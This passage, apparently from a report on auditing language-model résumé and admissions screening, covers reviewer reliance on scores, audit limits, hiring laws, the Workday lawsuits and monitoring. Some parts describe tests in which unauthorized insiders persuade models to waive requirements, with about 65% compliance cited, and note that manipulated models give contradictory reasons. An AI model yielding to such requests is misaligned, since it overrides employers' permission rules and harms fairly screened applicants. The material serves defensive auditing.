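| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who checked them, then searched | 0.854 |

The gain from 0.813 to 0.854 is small, and recruiters chose which jobs to use the recommendations for, so differences between the jobs could explain it. A comparison within the same jobs is more convincing. Where recruiters checked the recommendations, the AI's top choices had a ratio of 0.710 and the people recruiters contacted from its list had a ratio of 0.791, so review did change the outcome. But the ratio doesn't measure whether recruiters found better candidates, and the matching system wasn't a chatbot.

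The best evidence on the quality of the people selected is still Aka and colleagues' finding that recruiters with an AI interview report chose more candidates who passed a later interview. The report changed their choices. Their finalists' résumé scores were 5.6 points lower on average, but about 48% had at least mid-level ratings in every skill, compared with 23% of the other finalists. However, people made the decisions in both this study and Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, so neither shows that people and AI together choose better than AI alone.

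### Making review more independent

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* argues that having a person in the process is weak evidence of control unless that person has the time, authority and information to correct the system. Several procedures could help reviewers correct it, but most are only proposals, and nobody seems to have tested them directly on recruiters using a language model.

#### Judging before seeing the score

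*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that professionals record their own conclusion, the main evidence and their confidence from 0 to 100 before the software shows them the model's answer. The same procedure would be easy to build into a hiring dashboard. The anchoring experiment gives the procedure some indirect support, but the accounting paper leaves open whether it would reduce harmful reliance on the model or make people stick to their own initial mistakes.

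The Jobindex results point slightly against this idea, since recruiters who saw the AI's suggestions before searching contacted a more balanced group. That comparison wasn't randomized, so the evidence is weak.

The main drawback of having recruiters read every application first is that the model then saves them very little time. An employer could instead require an independent judgment only for applicants near the cutoff and for a random sample of the rest.

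#### Sampling the rejected

Having reviewers judge applications before they see the model's recommendation doesn't help applicants whom the model rejects and nobody reads. Reviewers can check for wrong rejections if a random sample of these applications is mixed, unmarked, into their normal batch, which takes less work than interviewing some of the applicants. If 2% of the model's rejections are wrong, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of containing at least one mistake, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. Reviewers may not recognize a mistake, so two of them should read each application.

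#### Hiding the rank

The software can use scores to decide which applications enter a batch, then show them in random order without their scores or ranks. It can still show the passages relevant to each requirement. This removes the anchoring effect of the scores and the effect of the ranked order with almost no extra effort, though it doesn't help applicants left out of the batch. Jobindex already hides names, photographs and gender in its search results, but Kaya and Bogers didn't test what difference that made.

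#### Logging overrides and testing reliance

Gaudeul and colleagues suggest checking whether the decisions in which people overrule the AI favor particular groups. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* adds that researchers should measure how long reviewers take, how often they correct the model and how serious the remaining errors are. A log should therefore record the model's score, the reviewer's decision, the reason for any difference and the time spent.

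An override rate means little by itself. If reviewers overrule the model 1% of the time, the model may be excellent or the reviewers may not be reading. An employer can find out by adapting the admissions experiment. It takes past applications from near the cutoff and randomly shows each reviewer either a high or a low score for the same application:

$$\text{reliance} = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{high score shown}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{low score shown})$$

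Lee and colleagues point out that deliberately showing worse scores for real applicants would be unethical, but nobody loses a place if the decisions on those applications are already final. With 200 reviews in each group and an acceptance rate of about 50%, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 14 percentage points, so it is likely to miss a subtle influence but can reveal whether reviewers mostly follow the score. If a randomly chosen score raises the acceptance rate by 40 percentage points, the reviewers are largely following the model, and any errors or biases that earlier tests found in it will mostly reach the applicants.

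## Deciding whether to deploy: acceptance limits, legal duties and monitoring

A test result is useful for a decision only if someone has decided beforehand what result would be good enough. An employer that sets the limit after seeing the results, and perhaps after signing a contract, can find a reason to accept almost any result.

### An audit from start to finish

Suppose a hospital group receives 5,000 applications a year for nursing and billing clerk jobs and 1,000 for equipment technician jobs. (The numbers in this example are invented.) It plans to have a language model score each résumé from 0 to 100. Applicants who score at least 70 would get a phone interview and the rest would be rejected, after a recruiter approves both lists.

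Experienced recruiters first write down what should raise the score. A nursing license is an absolute requirement, so staff will check it against the official register and keep it out of the score. A relevant certificate should count as much as one to three years of experience. A career gap of a year should not lower the score.

The group then sets a limit for each test, both for all applications together and for the part where the model does worst. When the group's own recruiters reread applications near the cutoff a month later, they changed about 10% of their decisions, so the model should change no more than that. For the comparison of names, the whole 95% confidence interval has to fall inside the limit, because a small test can easily miss a real gap.

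The first configuration fails early, because a one-year career gap lowers the score by 1.8 points. The group has its software give the model the number of years in each job instead of the dates. This removes the penalty, but it also changes what the model reads, so the tester starts again from the first test. The second round gives these results:

| Test | Limit | All applications | Weakest part |
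|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a certificate | 1 to 3 years of experience | 2.1 years | 2.8 years (clerks) |
| Cost of a one-year gap | At most 0.5 points | 0.1 points | 0.3 points (nurses) |
| Decisions that differ between two runs | At most 5% overall and 10% near the cutoff | 4.0% | 21% (near the cutoff) |
| Better candidate gets the higher score | At least 90% overall and 85% in each job | 90.8% | 74% (technicians) |
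| Gap between White and Black names, 95% interval | Within 1 point overall and 2 in each job | −0.4 to +0.8 | −0.4 to +1.8 (technicians) |
| Unauthorized requests to waive a requirement that succeed | At most 3% | 0.7% | 2% (technicians) |
| Reviewers' reliance on the score | At most 15 points | 33 points | Not measured by job |

The model passes two of these tests on average but fails them in the cases that matter. In the repeatability test, the tester had the model score 1,000 past applications twice, and 40 decisions (4%) changed. Of those 40, 32 were among the 150 applications within five points of the cutoff, where 21% of decisions changed. Only eight changed among the other 850, which kept the overall rate low.

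For validity, the model gave the better candidate the higher score in 192 of 200 pairs of nurses, 188 of 200 pairs of clerks and 74 of 100 pairs of technicians. The total, 454 of 500, is just above the limit. With only 100 pairs, the true rate for technicians could be from about 65% to 83%, but even 83% is below the limit. Such a drop is realistic, since Castleman and colleagues also found lower validity for nurse practitioners than for software engineers.

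The limit for names is looser within each job because each job has too few pairs for a tighter one. The tester used 2,000 pairs per job, and 6% of them were discordant. Even if the names made no difference, the interval would extend about 1.1 points in each direction, so every job would fail a limit of 1 point. Halving the margin would take four times as many pairs. The group runs the same test for sex, and for age by changing the graduation dates on an otherwise identical résumé.

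#### Reject, restrict or use

The group decides to restrict the tool. Recruiters will read all the technicians' applications themselves. They will also read every nurse and clerk application that scores between 65 and 75, and decide without seeing the score, because the last test showed that they follow it too closely. If 15% of the 5,000 nurse and clerk applications each year fall in this range, recruiters will read 750 of them, which takes 75 hours at six minutes each.

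This leaves a new boundary at 65, where a small change in the score decides whether anyone reads the application. This does less harm, because a recruiter would probably have rejected most of those applicants anyway. The group still has to read some of the applications below 65, since those rejections would probably count as automated under the ICO's test.

Restricting a tool works only if the employer can tell in advance which applicants the failure affects. A job title and a score are easy to check. If the model had instead failed for applicants who describe their work in an unusual way, nobody could have reliably sent them to a recruiter, and the group should have rejected the tool. The group should also have rejected it if the model had failed in all three jobs.

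### What the audit covers, and when it expires

The group's results apply to one complete configuration. Roy and colleagues say an organization's tests must cover the screening rules, prompts, form of answer, permissions and treatment of applicants' text. For example, in their results, when insiders without the authority to override a decision asked for it to be overridden, the models complied about 65% of the time. Setting clear permission rules and separating inputs reduced this to about 1% with the same models.

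A test of permissions needs both authorized and unauthorized requests, because a system that refuses every exception would score perfectly on requests from unauthorized insiders but would also block an administrator who is entitled to waive a requirement.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Model or model version | Everything |
| Instructions, examples or company text in the prompt | Everything |
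| Form of answer | Everything, after setting a new cutoff |
| Application form or text extraction | Everything |
| Cutoff | Repeatability, selection rates and gaps between groups at the new cutoff, using stored scores |
| Type of job | Weights, validity and equal treatment for that job |
| Dashboard or reviewers | Reliance on the score |

Rewording the prompt cut Gemma's criterion validity from 0.96 to 0.69, so even a small edit justifies retesting everything. The employer can save effort by reusing the same test applications and releasing several edits together. Its contract should also require the vendor to keep the model version fixed and give notice before changing it.

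### What the law requires an auditor to measure

#### New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is probably the best-known audit law for hiring software. Employers may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least 10 business days before using the tool.

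The city's rules require audits to report selection-rate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. They set no minimum ratio and leave out age and disability. They also don't require tests of repeatability or validity, so a program that gave every applicant a random score could do very well in an audit.

For tools that give scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. This can miss a gap at the employer's real cutoff. Suppose the scores of a large group and a small group follow bell curves with the same spread, but the small group's average is 0.2 standard deviations lower. About 50% of the large group and 42% of the small one score above the median, a ratio of 0.84, so the published audit would pass the four-fifths rule. If the employer interviews only the top 10%, the shares are about 10% and 6.9%, and the ratio falls to 0.69,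 which fails the rule.

Enforcement has been weak. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that the agency has since begun its own investigations and issued its first substantial fines. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day. An employer may also conclude that the law doesn't apply to it, because the city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other criterion or overrides other conclusions.

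#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classifies systems as high-risk if they filter job applications, evaluate candidates or determine admission to education. The duties for these systems were to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027.

The Act's requirements are much closer than those of New York's law to the tests described here. Providers will have to examine their data for bias, keep technical records, and design systems that are accurate, robust and consistent over time. Employers and universities that use the systems must assign competent people to oversee them, monitor how the systems work, and keep logs for at least six months. Public universities will also have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights.

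The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't specify how often a system should choose the better candidate or how many decisions may change between runs. Technical standards may set some of these limits, but until then each organization has to set and defend its own. The EU's data protection law already restricts decisions that software makes without real human involvement.

#### American states

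State laws mostly prohibit a result or require a notice, without specifying a test:

| State and rule | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Human Rights Act as amended from January 2026 | Notice that the employer uses AI; no discriminatory effect; no use of ZIP codes as a stand-in for a protected group | How to measure the effect; no compulsory audit |
| California, civil rights rules from October 2025 | No discrimination through automated systems; records for four years | Testing is optional, but its quality and results can count for or against an employer in court |
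| California, privacy rules on automated decisions from January 2027 | Notice, access to information and, in many cases, a way to opt out | How to show that a tool works |
| Colorado, the 2026 law that replaced its 2024 AI Act, from January 2027 | Mainly notice, explanations and human review | Any fixed measure of repeatability or validity |

California's privacy rules are unusual in referring to validity. They let a business refuse a person's request to opt out of a tool that assesses ability for hiring or admission if the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An employer that wants to rely on this exception has good reason to test the tool's validity. The rules apply to businesses, so they don't cover most colleges.

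Since October 1, 2026, employers in Connecticut have been unable to use AI as a defense against a discrimination claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). In August 2026, California's legislature passed SB 947, a bill on automated decisions that concerns firing and discipline but not hiring.

Federal employment law applies everywhere, but the government's view of it has changed. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group can be illegal even without intent to discriminate, unless the employer shows that the practice relates to the job. So validity usually becomes a legal question only after someone finds a gap between groups. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued in a memo that the federal guidelines on disparate impact conflict with Title VII, the main law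 against employment discrimination. Mills reports that 14 state attorneys general responded in September that the doctrine remains valid. Courts don't have to follow the memo, and applicants can still sue.

#### Race in American admissions

Most American laws on hiring software don't cover admissions, but the US Supreme Court has limited what a university may reward. In June 2023, it ruled in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* that the race-conscious admissions programs at Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unlawful. Applicants may still write about how race affected their lives, and a university may give credit for the courage or ability they showed, but not for race itself. It also may not use essays to bring back racial preferences.

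A language model that reads essays could easily let an applicant's race affect the score, even if nobody asked it to. To test for this, the tester should write several versions of an essay that describe the same obstacle and the same response to it but mention different racial backgrounds, and check that the scores match. A second comparison can keep the background the same and change how the applicant responded to the obstacle, because the university may want the score to reflect that.

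Credit for a fee waiver or first-generation status doesn't depend on an applicant's race. But in guidance from July 2025, the Justice Department treated even race-neutral criteria as potentially unlawful if a university chooses them as substitutes for race. A university should therefore record why it gives credit for hardship and how much weight it intends that credit to have.

### The lawsuits against Workday and Eightfold

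*Mobley v. Workday* is the main lawsuit over who is responsible when hiring software discriminates. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023, alleging that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and was rejected every time. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

In 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* that Workday had intended to discriminate, but she let Mobley sue Workday as an agent of the employers. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that Workday's customers had plausibly handed it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a nationwide age-discrimination claim, though Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go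 Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the bar at this stage is low.

The ruling of June 22, 2026 went further on the vendor's own liability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that California's anti-discrimination law can apply to Workday because it allegedly designs and runs its tools there, even when the applicant and the job are elsewhere. Workday can be directly liable under that law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable.

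Another claim the court let proceed is that the software uses "proxy indicators" of illness or disability to screen people out. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) cites employment gaps as an example, so the hospital group's test of career gaps also has legal value. Workday replied that its tools consider only job qualifications and don't make hiring decisions.

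Employers keep a large share of the responsibility. Strydom's *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (2026) explains that the claims against Workday as an agent cover what its own AI does, not screening by criteria an employer set. An employer should be able to show which features it switched on, which criteria it chose and why.

#### Bias tests that nobody else can see

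Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that, under a ruling of May 29, 2026, Workday doesn't have to hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had selected the data and the tests were done for legal advice. Mentioning the tests in a public fact sheet didn't change this. The ruling matters to anyone who relies on a vendor's assurances.

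For the same reason, Maatman and colleagues advise companies to run bias tests under their lawyers' direction. This advice is understandable for a defendant, but it lets a vendor truthfully say it tests for bias while keeping the results secret. A buyer should ask for the results before signing and run its own audit whether or not the vendor shares them.

#### Where the case stands

In the latest reported ruling, from July 2026, the judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. On September 14, the plaintiffs asked to proceed as a class action. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday opposed that request on November 10 and also asked the court to break up the age claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined. The hearing is on March 9, 2027.

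Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of those people. It also points out that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. The second argument is weaker than it sounds, because most applicants would report rejection or silence with or without AI. Dayton's BIN 1340, in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), cites testimony that employers received 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made 27 million offers, fewer than 8 per 100 applications. A useful comparison needs rejection rates by age, but Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages.

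#### Other vendors

In January, applicants sued Eightfold, the company behind the Match Score model, under laws on consumer reports, which were written with credit checks and similar files in mind (Bloomberg Government, *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants*, 2026). They allege that Eightfold collects information about people online and sells rankings to employers without giving them a chance to correct mistakes. They also allege that it does this without applicants' knowledge or consent (*Lawsuit Claims Eightfold AI Unlawfully Collects Job Applicants’ Data, Ranks Their Candidacy*).

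In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it supplies software for employers' internal use and isn't a consumer reporting agency (summarized in MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). The court doesn't seem to have ruled yet. If the plaintiffs win, the accuracy of each applicant's report would matter legally, so testers would have to check the facts in individual reports even if the tool treated all groups alike.

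### What one employer's audit can't detect

If one employer wrongly rejects an applicant, another may still hire them. This is less likely when the employers' models make the same mistakes, and an audit of any single employer can't reveal that the mistakes are shared. In the extreme case, called systemic exclusion, every institution in a market rejects the same person.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models rate 1,800 résumé-job pairs, with 60 résumés for each of 30 jobs. They rated 450 of the pairs by hand and counted the difference between a model's rating and their own as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. The correlation was almost the same for models from the same company, so an employer can't get a fully independent opinion by switching vendors.

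More accurate models also made more similar errors. According to the researchers' regression, the correlation rises to about 0.74 if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average:

$$0.653 + 0.015 + 0.028 + 0.043 = 0.739$$

The first number is the starting point, the next two are the effects of each model's accuracy, and the last is the extra effect when both models are accurate.

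These correlations are probably somewhat too high. If the human rating of a résumé is two points too harsh, accurate models will all appear two points too generous, and their apparent errors will match. The researchers' multiple-choice tests avoid this problem because the right answers are known. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random errors. More accurate models agreed more there too, though this may be partly because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

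#### A simulated job market

Kim and colleagues then simulated markets in which every firm advertises the same job and interviews the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms choosing at random, the chance that nobody interviews a given applicant is

$$(1 - 0.25)^{20} \approx 0.3\%$$

If all 20 firms use the same model, they interview the same people, and 75% of applicants get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model instead, about 20% got none. That is far fewer than with a single model, but far more than if the firms' choices were independent.

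Some of that 20% is reasonable, because some résumés don't suit the job. Human recruiters would also agree about many applicants, but the simulation doesn't compare the models with them. The models therefore don't account for the whole difference between 0.3% and 20%.

A second simulation added a limit on hiring. Sixty applicants competed for jobs at 30 firms with one vacancy each, and each applicant ranked the firms in random order. With the number of jobs fixed, a shared model changes who gets hired but not how many people do.

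In a smaller version with human ratings, the firms did worst among the model-based markets when they all used one randomly chosen model, because they all missed the same strong applicants. They did best when each used one of the newest models from the different companies. Those models made more similar errors than randomly chosen ones, but their greater accuracy more than made up for this. The newest models in the study were from 2024, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, so the balance could be different now.

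Applicants who found a job got one they liked better, on average, when every firm used the same model. The applicants the model ranked highest had many offers to choose from, while people in a more varied market had fewer. A shared model also reduced the advantage of sending many applications. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made someone about twice as likely to find a job with a shared model, and about seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

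These benefits are real, but average satisfaction counts only the applicants who found a job. The simulation also treats each market separately. In a real search lasting months, a shared model could pass over the same people in one market after another.

#### Who could measure it

Measuring systemic exclusion would require following the same applicants across many employers. A vendor seems best placed to do this, and Workday says more than 11,500 organizations use its software. But the court found that Workday doesn't control its customers' applicant data, so a vendor might need its customers' permission. None of the laws described above requires anyone to measure systemic exclusion.

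An employer can still reduce its own contribution. Jain and colleagues, whom Kim and colleagues cite, argue that when machine learning is used to allocate scarce places, the allocation should include some randomness. The hospital group could fill two or three of every 50 interview slots with randomly chosen qualified applicants whom the model rejected. Those interviews would also show how often the model's rejections are wrong.

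### Monitoring after launch

A tool that passed its audit in January can fail in June if the provider has updated the model, the mix of applicants has changed or the reviewers have become less careful.

#### What to log

For each application, the log should contain the text the model received, the model and prompt versions, every score, the cutoff and the final decision. It should also record who made the decision and whether they had seen the score. Workday's dispute over which applicants were scored shows why an employer should keep these records for each applicant, not just a list of the features it switched on.

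Each request for an exception needs its own entry, recording who made it and what authority they had. Roy and colleagues found that successfully manipulating a model can make its decision, list of qualifications and stated reasons contradict one another, even when the decision stays the same. Software can check for such contradictions, for example a shortlisted applicant whose record says a required license is missing.

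#### What to sample

The hospital group could score 30 reference applications with each weekly batch. Suppose a single score varies by about 2 points from run to run. The average of 30 then varies by 2/√30, or 0.37 points. If the group investigates only when the average moves by more than 1.1 points, three times that amount, it will have a false alarm about once in 370 weeks. It should also count how many reference applications cross the cutoff, because the average can stay the same while some scores rise and others fall.

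Every quarter, two recruiters could read 100 rejected applications without knowing the model's decision. If the audit found that 2% of rejections were wrong and that rate had not changed, they would find six or more mistakes less than 2% of the time. If the rate had risen to 8%, a threshold of six mistakes would detect the increase in about four quarters out of five.

Appeals are another way to find errors, and applicants value being able to appeal. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) had 1,919 American job seekers each choose eight times between two hypothetical hiring systems. A right to have a person reconsider a rejection made a system 15.6 percentage points more likely to be chosen, compared with 6.8 points for an independent bias audit. Having a person make the decision added about 27 points, roughly as much as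 cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%.

Participants didn't value an appeal more when the system made more mistakes, so applicants seem to want one for more than error correction. Participants only made choices on a screen, which doesn't show how well appeals work. An employer also still needs the random sample to estimate its overall error rate, because many wrongly rejected people won't appeal and a count of successful appeals would miss them.

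#### When to stop

Before launch, the employer should write rules for when to stop using the tool and give one person the authority to apply them without approval from the vendor or the manager who bought it.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The reference average moves by more than 1.1 points | Stop automated rejections until the cause is clear |
| Six or more of 100 sampled rejections are wrong | Stop, and repeat the validity test for each job |
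| An unauthorized person succeeds in waiving a requirement | Stop accepting exceptions, and check the log for others |
| The provider changes the model without notice | Stop, and repeat the whole audit |
| A group's selection rate falls sharply | Compare its applicants' qualifications, and repeat the matched tests before the next batch |

The employer doesn't need to stop immediately after the last finding, because the applicants themselves may have changed, for example after a recruitment campaign at a new college. It should stop if the matched tests show a gap beyond the limit.

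An organization that stops using the tool also has to reconsider the applicants already affected. If the reference scores were normal on March 3 and wrong on March 10, recruiters should reread every application the model rejected between those dates, and the employer should keep the interview places open until they finish.
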